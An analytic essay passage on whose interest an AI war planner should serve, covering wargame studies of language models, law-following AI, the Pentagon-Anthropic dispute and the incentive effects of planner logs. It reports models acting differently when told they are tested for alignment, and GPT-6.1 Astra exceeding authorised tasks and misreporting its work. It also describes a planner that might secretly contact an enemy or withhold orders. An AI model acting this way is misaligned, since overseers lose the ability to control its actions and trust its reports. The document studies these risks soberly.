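However, removing the character isn't a reliable remedy. In the 41 scenarios where the payoffs favoured the green outcome, the larger Qwen model reached a stable outcome in 96% of runs with neither a character nor a payoff table. When the table was added, the rate fell to 17%. The table listed four payoffs for each of 16 possible outcomes, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad accept may have been too much for the models to process. Larger models might cope better. In *AI Arms and Influence*, which used much more capable models, each model kept its own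 style of play whichever of the two leaders it represented.

### When the model knows it is a test

These experiments are useful for judging a planner only if models behave similarly outside them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that telling models they are being tested for alignment can greatly change their answers. He told 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, that they were the leader of a country deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. The prompt gave the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high, for 32 possible scenarios. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario. Chupilkin then repeated everything with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt,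 for a total of 12,800 judgments.

The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on ratings in 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims did in 12. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, since the evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims was mixed.

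Of the factors in the prompt, domestic support is the closest to the leader's political survival. High support raised willingness by 0.60 standard deviations of each model's own answers when the prompt did not say that the model's values were being tested, and by 0.30 when it did. An auditor who announces such a test could therefore find only half of a planner's usual tendency to favour leaders who are popular at home, and the planner's lower ratings would also make it look safer overall.

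Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones, and checking which facts change a model's answer as well as the answer itself. He doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. His study is limited by the unusual bluntness of the added sentence and by a prompt about starting a war, with no option to negotiate. Even without the added sentence, a request to rate an imaginary war from 0 to 100 looks like a test, so the baseline may differ from how the models would behave in real use.

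### The leader's own fate

The clearest threat to a leader in these prompts is in the Regime Survival scenario from *AI Arms and Influence*. Defeat there means "imprisonment or execution of your leadership", but it also means the subjugation of the country's people and the end of national independence, so the leader and the country both have reason to keep fighting. GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear campaign in this scenario partly by the danger of "coup dynamics". A coup would threaten the leader, but it could also weaken the state's defence, and the scenario can't show which concern mattered.

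Personal motives also appear in the profile of one of the two leaders, whose main concerns are state prestige, ideology and personal legacy. All three favour standing firm, so again they don't conflict with the state's interest as the briefing presents it. The prompt in Chupilkin's alignment study doesn't include what will happen to the leader after the war, and the baseline prompt in his repeated game has no leader.

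These studies show that models respond to goals, roles and deadlines, but none tests what a model does when the best available peace for the state would ruin the leader the model advises.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could use two versions of the earlier worked example, both with an offer worth 40 to the country. In the losing war, the chance of recovery is 0.2 and fighting on is worth 22. In the winnable war, the chance is 0.7 and fighting on is worth 52. The leader would lose office by signing in either war. In some prompts she would then face prison and in others a comfortable retirement, but the payoffs to the country would stay the same.

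The leader's interest and the state's differ in two of the four combinations. Testing both would also identify a model that gives the right advice in the losing war only because it prefers peace.

| What drives the advice | Losing war, prison after signing | Winnable war, comfortable retirement |
|---|---|---|
| State interest | Settle | Fight on |
| Leader survival | Fight on | Settle |
| A general preference for peace | Settle | Settle |
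| A general preference for fighting | Fight on | Fight on |

The experimenter could also measure how much weight a model puts on the leader by raising the enemy's offer until the model advises her to accept. In the losing war, the country should accept anything above 22. If the leader faces prison, a model that puts a weight $w$ on her survival and $1-w$ on the state's result will accept only offers above

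$$0.22 + 0.2 \times \frac{w}{1-w}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that first accepts at 30 out of 100 is therefore acting as if $w$ were about 0.29, whatever its prompt told it to pursue.

The same prompts should then vary the objective (the best result for the country, the leader's best chance of keeping office, or none), the role (adviser or leader), and whether the model is told that this is a test. Combined with the two wars and two fates, this makes 48 conditions, or 3,600 runs per model at 75 runs each. The most important comparison changes only the leader's fate when a model told to serve the country advises on the losing war. It would have 300 runs on each side, enough for a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in how often the model recommends settling.

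The wars should involve invented countries and be described in many different ways. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that recognised Vietnam or the First World War might likewise repeat what the real leaders did. Some prompts should also mention the leader's trial only in the background briefing, where a real planner would be most likely to find it.

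## Whose interest the planner should serve

The models in those experiments often pursued whatever goal the prompt gave them, so it matters who chooses the goal. Soldiers, civil servants and government lawyers have long had a similar argument about whom they serve. Some say they serve whoever lawfully holds office, and others say they serve the state even when the officeholder wants something else. People who distrust both answers want several institutions to set the planner's goals, or at least want to see the state's best option next to the leader's.

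### Serving the leader in office

The political scientist Arnold Wolfers argued in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that defining the national interest requires value judgments. The phrase implies that a policy puts the nation's demands above those of individuals and smaller groups, but little else. Security means protecting things a country already values, and people disagree about which matter most and what to give up for them. Since almost everybody favours national security, a politician can use the words to make a preferred policy look necessary. The 40 points for settling in the worked example have the same weakness, because they depend on somebody's judgment of what lost lives and territory were worth.

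If no reading of the national interest is neutral, somebody needs the authority to choose one, and in a democracy that is the elected government. Peter Feaver, who studies relations between politicians and the armed forces, calls this a "right to be wrong". Under this norm, an officer who thinks a lawful order is a mistake should argue against it and then carry it out. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) calls this the principal norm for democracies and accepts that it strains military professionalism.

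Feaver's argument rests on who answers to the public, not on whether politicians judge wars better than generals do. Faculti's *No Right to Be Wrong* (2023) includes this public accountability in its summary of the model. In *Supreme Command*, the scholar Eliot Cohen came closer to claiming that politicians judge better, with admiring studies of Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion overruling their officers. Duck of Minerva's *Being Wrong* (2011) found the book persuasive but objected that it has no case of a politician overriding good advice and getting it wrong, such as Donald Rumsfeld on the size of the force that invaded Iraq. Such a case wouldn't undermine Feaver's argument. Feaver also saw this kind of disagreement firsthand. Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* notes that he served on George W. Bush's National Security Council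 at the time of the 2007 surge in Iraq, a decision that many senior officers doubted.

An AI planner fails Feaver's condition because voters can't dismiss it as they can a president, and few of them could name the people who wrote its objective.

On this view, elections hold leaders accountable by making them fear losing office. They are meant to push a president who wants a second term to end an unpopular war, and a planner that ignored public opinion would work against that.

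This argument works well for only some kinds of fear, because it requires voters to see the decision and judge it before they vote. Kissinger proposed putting off the withdrawal from Vietnam until after the 1972 election, which would have kept voters from seeing the likely result in time. In Downs and Rocke's model, the fear of dismissal that deters a leader from starting a reckless war also pushes her to continue a losing one. A prime minister who fears that a small coalition partner will bring her down is answering to that party's supporters, who may be a few per cent of the country. And a leader who fears prison or a coup isn't responding to voters at all.

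### Serving the state

American military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution but, unlike enlisted soldiers, do not also swear to obey the president. From August 1934, German soldiers had to swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. The American officers' oath reflects the idea that leaders hold office in trust. If that idea is right, a leader's wish to stay in office is a private interest, and a planner that belongs to the state should not advance it.

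Samuel Huntington, whose work shaped the study of civilian control, seems to support the opposite view. He thought a professional officer corps should carry out the wishes of "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, quotes him in *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) but asks whether civilian control means only control by civilians in the executive branch. If the legislature has authority too, a planner that serves civilian authority doesn't automatically serve the president.

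American lawyers have a similar dispute over who a government lawyer's client is. A lawyer who works for an organisation represents the organisation, not the people who run it, according to the American Bar Association's model rules. Under the Association's commentary, a government lawyer's client may be an agency, a whole branch or the government as a whole. Courts have split on the question. In 1998 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Bruce Lindsey, a White House lawyer, could not use attorney-client privilege to keep evidence of possible crimes from a grand jury, because his loyalty didn't lie solely with the office he advised. In 2005 an appeals court in New York let a lawyer for the governor of Connecticut use the privilege in a similar case, reasoning that officials need candid legal advice.

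The law professor Geoffrey Miller argued in 1987 that a government lawyer shouldn't try to serve "the public interest" directly, since there are as many versions of it as there are people thinking about it. Wolfers's objection is the same, and it would apply to a planner with its own theory of the national interest. But neither side of the lawyers' dispute thinks that the government's lawyer represents the president as a private person. Bill Clinton hired his own lawyers to represent him personally. A leader who wants advice on how a peace deal would affect her career can likewise ask her party.

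We can also exclude a private stake without knowing what the national interest is. We don't need to know the right verdict to say that a judge shouldn't hear a case against a company whose shares she owns. Wolfers's point is therefore an objection to a planner that claims to know what the country should want, but a much weaker one to a planner that disregards the leader's survival.

The case against making an AI planner loyal to a leader personally also applies outside war. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation to seize or keep power illegally, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove that need. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make the same point about soldiers, police and officials, who can each refuse to cooperate. On 9 November 1918 General Wilhelm Groener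 told the German emperor that the army would march home under its generals but not under him. An automated staff loyal to the emperor would not have refused him in this way.

O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that AI agents be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, especially in government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which weigh a legal ban against the benefit of breaking it. They think the law is a more legitimate guide than a developer's own values because people in a republic broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts settle disputes about what it means.

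Requiring a planner to follow the law limits how it can help end a war but doesn't give it a goal. The planner couldn't help a leader cancel an election unlawfully or bribe legislators to keep the war going, but in most countries a leader who turns down a good peace to keep her job breaks no law. O'Keefe and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each agent has one principal, whereas a planner's hardest problem may be deciding which of several possible principals to serve. Their proposal might not cover a planner that only writes advice, because the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals independently and take actions directly.

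Nobody yet knows how to guarantee law-following behaviour either, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the proposal's legal foundations separately from its technical feasibility, and the technical feasibility deserves more caution. The models Chupilkin tested gave quite different answers about war when he told them he was testing their values, so a planner that obeyed the law during testing might behave differently in use.

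### Serving a procedure

Under company law, a director who stands to gain from a deal declares that interest, and directors with no stake decide. This handles the conflict of interest without relying on anyone's theory of what is good for the company. A similar rule for war would have the legislature, cabinet and military staff set the planner's goals together, so that no single person's fears dominate.

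The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that there are limits on combining several members' preferences. Suppose a rule turns any set of members' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Suppose it also ranks one option above another whenever every member does, and compares any two options using only members' rankings of those two. Arrow showed that a single member's preferences must then always prevail. A planner that adopts the leader's ranking meets these conditions by making her the dictator, in Arrow's technical sense.

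Suppose three institutions rank three policies like this.

| Institution | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Settle | Hold the line | Attack |
| Cabinet | Hold the line | Attack | Settle |
| General staff | Attack | Settle | Hold the line |

The general staff wants to win or get out, and likes a stalemate least. The institutions prefer settling to holding the line, holding the line to attacking, and attacking to settling, each by two to one. A planner that followed the majority could never reach a final choice, because every policy loses to another. If it compared the policies two at a time and dropped the loser, whichever policy it left out of the first comparison would win. The person who sets the order therefore decides the outcome, and that person may well be the leader.

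Such procedures can still work in some cases despite Arrow's result. If the general staff preferred holding the line to settling, everyone's views would fit on a spectrum from concession to attack, and holding the line would beat both alternatives. Instead of trying to agree on a full ranking, the institutions could each rule out certain outcomes, such as losing the capital or accepting foreign troops, although together they might rule out everything the enemy would accept. The planner could also add up numerical scores, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover, but someone would have to choose the weights and scales. In the earlier example, changing those choices reversed the advice even though the facts stayed the same.

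Side-by-side reporting keeps the two interests separate. The planner would show each option's value to the state and its effect on the leader's chance of staying in office, and the leader would still decide. This fits a standard for officers that Feaver reports in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015). The scholar Jim Golby argued that we should ask whether officers gave candid, expert advice before the decision, not when they should resign.

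It is hard to decide who should read the report. If only the leader sees it, the state has given her a guide to her own survival. If the legislature sees it too, she has a strong reason to keep the planner away from the war's most sensitive questions, and the enemy would learn from a leak how badly she needs to keep fighting. Someone must also estimate the leader's chance of prison or a coup for the report, and few officials would volunteer to do that.

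A narrower report could show only the state's ranking and whether guaranteeing the leader's safety would make a settlement easier to reach. It would not help her prolong the war, and it would show the country when offering her a safe exit might help.

### Developers' rules on whom a model serves

AI companies have published rules on whom their models should obey, though mainly with ordinary customers in mind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) aims to meet the needs of users and developers while benefiting humanity, and uses a chain of command to deal with conflicts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers (organisations that build products on the model) and users, and that each instruction has a level of authority.

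A state has no place of its own in that ranking, so its authority depends on whether it is the developer or a user. Developers rank above users, so if a defence ministry builds the planner, it could write the national objective into the developer's instructions, and a president using the planner couldn't override it just by asking. If the president's office builds the planner, the same ranking protects her wishes from the ministry. The rules give authority to whoever set up the system, not to the public.

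Anthropic wrote a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, for the Claude models it offers generally. It says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document, so a planner built for an army might fall outside it. The constitution asks Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* points out that the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

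Under the constitution, legitimacy depends on whether someone is using fraud or getting around constitutional limits, whether checks such as elections and courts still apply, and whether the person is acting openly. A leader who used the war as a pretext to cancel an election would probably fail all three tests. A leader who publicly and lawfully rejected a good peace offer because accepting it would make her lose the election would probably pass, so these tests, like a requirement to follow the law, barely address the ordinary case of gambling for resurrection.

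Belshaw mainly complains that the document works well enough to make people complacent about who should write such rules. The blogger Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early for Anthropic to make the document hard to amend. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible for a first attempt, but a rule that the company can easily rewrite is a weak protection for a country. Companies have already changed their rules on military work. Erskine and Miller recount that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping a ban on developing weapons, and that in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

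### A dictator

Feaver's right to be wrong belongs to politicians who answer to voters, so a dictator doesn't have it, even if all her orders are legal under a constitution she wrote. The argument for law-following doesn't extend to a dictatorship either, because O'Keefe and colleagues base the law's legitimacy on its democratic origins. A procedure with several institutions doesn't help much when the dictator appoints all their members.

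It still makes sense in principle for the planner to serve the state, but the dictator decides which planner to buy, so in practice the question falls to foreign suppliers. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that Kim Jong-un could use perfectly obedient AI to crush dissidents and develop weapons. A supplier worried about this would do better to refuse the sale than to hope the dictator would honor a clause about the national interest after delivery.

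A planner devoted to a dictator's survival may give her less bad advice about war than one would expect. In Goemans's account, a dictator can usually survive a moderate defeat, so the planner might tell her to accept a reasonable peace. But a peace that suits the dictator can be terrible for her people. Saddam Hussein accepted a ceasefire in 1991, then used the forces he had left to crush uprisings in the south and north of Iraq.

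### A government without a majority

Netanyahu was a caretaker prime minister when he sought a strike on Iran in November 2026. A planner following the rule that it serves the lawful officeholder would have kept working for him. But the reason for that rule had weakened, because voters had just declined to give him a majority.

Serving the state gives no clear answer either, since the dispute was over what the state's interest required. A procedure gives a clearer one. Countries with British-style parliaments expect a caretaker government to avoid major commitments and to consult the opposition on those that can't wait. In July 1945, after the general election but before the votes were counted, Winston Churchill took Clement Attlee, the opposition leader, to the Potsdam conference. Attlee won and finished the conference as prime minister.

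A planner could follow the same convention by working only from goals that both the caretaker and the likely successor accept. That would give the opposition a veto, which is dangerous if an attack is coming. The planner would therefore need an exception for immediate self-defence, which a leader who wanted a war would try to use.

### A leader the state can't afford to lose

Sometimes a leader's fall would itself hurt the country, by starting a civil war or splitting the army. Her survival is then part of the country's interest, and a planner that ignored it would give bad advice. Leaders know this, and many claim to be indispensable.

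The claim is easier to test than it looks. Suppose her fall would cost the state $L$ points on average. In the losing war, settling brings her down for certain, so it is worth $40 - L$. Fighting on gives her one chance in five of surviving, so she falls anyway four times out of five, and it is worth

$$22 - 0.8L$$

Fighting on is better only if $0.2L$ is more than 18, so $L$ must be above 90. The whole range from disaster to recovery in that war is only 60 points. Therefore, even if a leader's fall would be a national calamity, that harm can't justify a gamble that would probably bring her down anyway.

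If the harm is real, the better response is to look for a peace that keeps her in place. On 10 August 1945 Japan's government offered to surrender if the emperor kept his prerogatives. The Allies answered that he would be subject to their supreme commander, but they left him on the throne, and his order helped persuade Japanese forces across Asia to surrender. General Douglas MacArthur later warned Washington that putting him on trial might require a million occupation troops. In this case the ruler survived and the peace was orderly, although many people in the countries Japan had invaded thought he had escaped justice.

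### A public that wants to fight on

In September 1905 Japan made peace with Russia without getting the money the public expected. Crowds rioted in Tokyo, and the government declared martial law there. Newspapers had reported a string of victories, but not that the army was running short of men, officers and money. Senior commanders wanted to end the war.

In the worked example, a public that believes the chance of recovery is 0.6, when it is really 0.2, will value fighting on at 46 and reasonably reject an offer of 40. A planner whose minimum terms came from a legislature with the same beliefs would make the same mistake. Publishing the true figure might change the public's mind, but it would also inform the enemy. Japan's leaders exercised the right to be wrong and settled against the public's wishes, which was probably the correct decision. They took the blame, and the cabinet resigned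 the following January.

People may also know the odds and still prefer to fight because they would rather risk disaster than live under occupation. If so, 40 was the wrong score for the settlement, and a planner that kept using it would be replacing the country's values with its designers'.

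## When the planner and the leader disagree

In the losing war from the worked example, a planner that serves the state recommends settling for 40 rather than fighting on for 22, while a leader who expects prison after signing would rather gamble. Better forecasts won't resolve this disagreement, since neither calculation contains a mistake. What happens next depends on what the leader can do about the advice, and on what the planner can do if she rejects it.

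### Advice a leader doesn't want

A leader who disagrees with the planner can most easily respond by ignoring it. On 12 September 1967 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, gave President Lyndon Johnson a report called "Implications of an Unfavorable Outcome in Vietnam". The report assumed a settlement, negotiated fairly soon, that favoured the Vietnamese Communists, rather than a military collapse. According to the US State Department's *316. Editorial Note*, it predicted permanent damage to America's international position, dissension at home and instability elsewhere in Southeast Asia, but said such risks were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated".

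In the terms of the worked example, the analysts raised the estimated value of settling, but they did not claim that it was higher than the value of fighting on or tell Johnson he could safely leave.

Seventeen days later, in a speech in San Antonio, Johnson offered to stop bombing North Vietnam if that would lead promptly to productive talks. He also said that seeing the war through would make a much larger one less likely. American troop numbers rose from about 486,000 at the end of 1967 to 536,000 a year later. Johnson had sent the first combat units and faced an election in November 1968, so he had the personal stake that Croco describes. But a president with no such stake could have read the same report and decided that the risks were still too high. Rolling Thunder Remembered's blog post *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (2017) quotes a claim that Johnson "tossed aside" the report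 after a cursory reading, but even if true, this doesn't show why he did so.

Secrecy made the report easy to ignore. Helms had asked for a quiet review, as Brimley and Campbell recount in *The Endgame in Iraq*, and the result stayed classified until the 1990s. According to a historian's essay, *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, the review was the only time between 1965 and January 1969 that American officials weighed the possible consequences of defeat in detail. An AI planner could produce a new estimate every morning. Daily estimates would be harder to ignore but more likely to leak, so the leader would have more reason to limit who could see them.

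A leader can also keep the planner and change what goes into it. In the same month as Helms's report, the CIA gave way in a dispute with the American command in Saigon over the size of the enemy's forces. Some of its analysts wanted to count part-time militia, which would have brought the total to around half a million. General Creighton Abrams had warned in August that the press would draw an "erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher figure. The agreed estimate left the militia out and stayed below 300,000, without anyone having to forge anything or Johnson having to ask for a lower number. This kind of pressure is hard to detect because the officers had a respectable argument that the militia did little fighting.

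How much someone must bias the inputs to change the planner's advice depends on the enemy's offer. Fighting on is worth $10 + 60p$ to the state, where $p$ is the chance of recovery. With an offer of 40, the leader's staff would have to push the estimate of $p$ from 0.2 to above 0.5 before the planner advised fighting. With an offer of 25, they would only have to push it above 0.25. A small bias is therefore most likely to change the advice when the terms are poor but still better for the state than fighting on.

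### Who can change the objective

If the inputs are hard to manipulate, the leader can change the planner's objective or supplier. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows who holds power over a military AI system once it is in use. The dispute raised the same question of who sets the limits, though it was not about ending wars.

The terms appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting in February he told Anthropic that other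 vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two days later that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Both sides therefore agreed that a company should have no veto over the conduct of a war, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic's two remaining restrictions amounted to such a veto.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and gave his department up to six months to switch to another supplier.

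The judge's findings about the technology matter more for a planner than the quarrel does. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was purely a contract term. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving it.

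A developer can therefore shape a planner's objective through training before delivery, and the customer can shape it through instructions afterwards. Even if a supplier's contract required its planner to rank options by the state's interest, the president's staff could tell the planner to rank them by her chance of re-election, and the supplier might never find out.

Training the objective into the model would make it harder to remove. The government's lawyers raised a similar concern when they argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

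A federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold a separate designation made under a different statute, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the label depends on what a supplier does, not why. On that reasoning, a developer that trained its planner to disregard a leader's political survival could lose its defence business, however good its motives, if the government called this a restriction on lawful use.

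On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

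Under an "any lawful use" clause, the legislature is the main body that could protect a planner's objective. Rewriting a war planner to serve the leader may be a lawful use unless a statute requires the planner to serve the state. Switching suppliers takes time, so a leader whose war may be lost within weeks would probably find it quicker to ignore the planner than to replace it.

### The record effect

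The record of a planner's recommendation to settle is dangerous for a leader who rejects the advice and then loses the war. Investigators could use it to show that she knew about the better option, and when. This risk may push her towards peace early in a war and away from it later.

Suppose, using invented values, that keeping office is worth 1 to the leader. If she settles now, she expects a retirement worth 0.3. If she fights on and loses, she expects 0.1, or 0 if a log shows that she rejected advice to settle. If she settles after rejecting that advice for months, she expects only 0.1, because people will ask why she didn't settle earlier and save the soldiers who died in between.

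| Moment in the war | Chance of recovery | No log: settle | No log: fight on | Log: settle | Log: fight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sixth month | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The planner recommends settling in both months, because 40 is worth more to the state than fighting on at either chance of recovery. In the first month, the leader refuses with or without a log. By the sixth, she would narrowly prefer to settle if there were no log, but with one she fights on because admitting the mistake has become so damaging to her.

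The log would have helped if the chance of recovery had been 0.25 in the first month. Fighting on would then have been worth about 0.33 to her without a log and 0.25 with one, so the log would have led her to accept. A log deters a leader from fighting on if she is close to settling anyway, but it makes settling harder for one who was not close and has already refused.

A log can also vindicate a leader by helping the public tell bad judgement from bad luck. If the chance of recovery was 0.6 when she refused the offer, the log would show that fighting on was right for the country at the time. She could settle once the odds had fallen and point to the change. So the record effect should be strongest for leaders who rejected good advice, and weak or even reversed for those who were unlucky. But this works only if the public believes the log, and people who know that the leader's office runs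 the planner have little reason to believe it.

Sealing the log for some years would weaken the trap, because a leader who settled late would have less to fear in the months that followed. It would also weaken the deterrent at the start and keep voters from learning about a refused offer before they voted. A compromise is to show the log at once to a few legislators with security clearance and publish it later, but the opposition members among them would have a motive to leak it.

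### Whether advice gives cover

A leader might be able to use the same recommendation as an excuse for ending the war, by telling the public that every analysis, including the machine's, favoured peace. If leaders can hide behind a machine when they start a war, as Erskine and Miller fear, they might also do so when they end one, and that could do some good.

Experiments on blame give the idea only modest support. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on representative American samples about judges who received advice from an algorithm. They expected people to blame a judge less for a bad outcome if she had followed the algorithm, and more if she had overruled it. They found neither pattern, and advice from an algorithm made no significant difference compared with advice from other sources. But participants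 blamed a judge more if they thought she had abdicated responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm. People could react the same way to a leader who used her planner to avoid responsibility.

Doctors may get more protection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system recommended the usual dose, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, the doctor got no similar protection for rejecting the advice and giving the usual dose.

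Both studies concern professionals whom the participants had no political reason to like or dislike. A wartime leader has supporters and opponents, and her opponents will probably blame her for signing whatever a computer recommended. It's also easier for a leader to deflect blame by citing an adviser whom the public trusts and she doesn't control. In March 1968 a group of eminent former officials, known as the Wise Men, told Johnson that the United States should begin to disengage from Vietnam. On 31 March he stopped most of the bombing of the North and announced that he wouldn't run again. The Wise Men had credentials that a secret CIA report lacked, but the Tet offensive had come between the report and their advice. Their advice may have persuaded Johnson, but he didn't use it to stay in office.

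### A planner that works for the leader

If the planner's objective is the leader's survival, there is no disagreement to resolve, and the state bears the cost. The planner could look for a peace that lasts just long enough. Suppose it can choose between a lasting settlement worth 40 and one that will look like 45 on election day but has a 60% chance of later collapsing to 15. The second is worth

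$$0.4 \times 45 + 0.6 \times 15 = 27$$

to the state, but a planner that scores the leader's position on election day prefers it. Kissinger worked out something similar for Nixon in conversation. A planner could compare hundreds of such deals, advise on which minister to dismiss and when, and try out speeches on simulated voters.

It could also find better gambles. In the losing war, a search for riskier plans might turn up one that raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 30% but otherwise ends in total ruin, worth 0 instead of 20. The leader prefers it for its better odds. To the state it is worth

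$$0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 0 - 10 = 14$$

which is 26 points below the settlement. Goemans and Fey's leaders look for this kind of plan too, but they need generals to devise it, and a general may object or resign.

A planner that served only the leader would sometimes help the country by accident. It would need accurate forecasts to protect her, so it would correct generals who exaggerated the chance of recovery. In the earlier case, the leader would settle if she knew the true chance was 0.2 but not if she believed the inflated figure of 0.4, so the planner's accurate forecast would end the war.

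It would also give investigators clearer evidence of motive than Nixon's critics have, who rely on a diary and on tapes that caught fragments of conversation. A prompt asking which peace date would most improve the leader's chances of re-election needs no interpretation, so she would want a planner that kept no logs. Record-keeping rules may therefore restrain a leader's planner more than rules about its objective, which she could evade by rephrasing her request.

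### What an enemy can do with the objective

An enemy who knows that the planner protects the leader can pay in personal safety instead of territory. Take the earlier planner with a weight $w$ on her survival, and let the safe exit on offer be worth $s$ to her. In the losing war, the planner accepts any settlement whose value to the state is at least

$$0.22 - (s - 0.2) \times \frac{w}{1-w}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. If $w$ is 0.5 and the enemy offers an exit worth 0.3, the planner accepts a settlement of 12 out of 100, when fighting on would be worth 22. At that weight, each further 0.1 of personal safety buys the enemy another 10 points of concessions. At a weight of 0.25 it buys only about 3.

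Enemies have always been able to bribe leaders, but they can't be sure what a human leader will accept, and the offer may insult her. An enemy that obtained a copy of the planner, or guessed which commercial model it was built on, could privately test thousands of offers and find the smallest one it would accept. The real negotiation would then start from that offer. Any leak of the weight the planner gives to the leader's survival would have much the same effect.

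The enemy can also use the objective to keep a war going. A winning side may prefer to let the loser gamble, as Goemans and Fey think Britain did in 1916–17. It could then announce that it would put the leader on trial, which would lower $s$ to 0 and lead her planner to recommend fighting on until the country had nothing left to bargain with.

Neither trick works on a planner that ignores the leader's fate. The best defence against the bribe is probably to keep personal terms out of the planner's comparison and have someone else handle the leader's safety after the state has chosen a settlement. The enemy could still make the offer to her directly.

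### A planner that acts against its leader

A planner that serves the state could respond to a leader's refusal in several ways, which carry very different risks.

| What the planner does | What the leader can still do | Harm if the planner is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises settlement | Anything | Almost none |
| Records its dissent for others to read | Anything, at a higher personal cost | Unfair blame, or a longer war through the record effect |
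| Refuses to help plan further attacks | Use human staff or another system | Delay, possibly during a real emergency |
| Acts alone, for example by contacting the enemy or withholding orders | Perhaps nothing, if she finds out too late | The country may lose a war it should have continued, or be bound by terms nobody chose |

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking back, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. It also turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to balance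 this persistence against staying within limits (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*).

None of these tests involved a war or a leader, and nothing suggests that the model was defending anybody's interest against its user's. The tests are still relevant because people would have to trust a planner that acted alone to judge the limits of its authority and to report truthfully what it had done, and the model lacked the qualities this requires.

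The UK's AI Security Institute found a related weakness in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cyber tests, the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation. A planner that reasoned this way could easily decide to send the enemy a private message because nobody had forbidden it.

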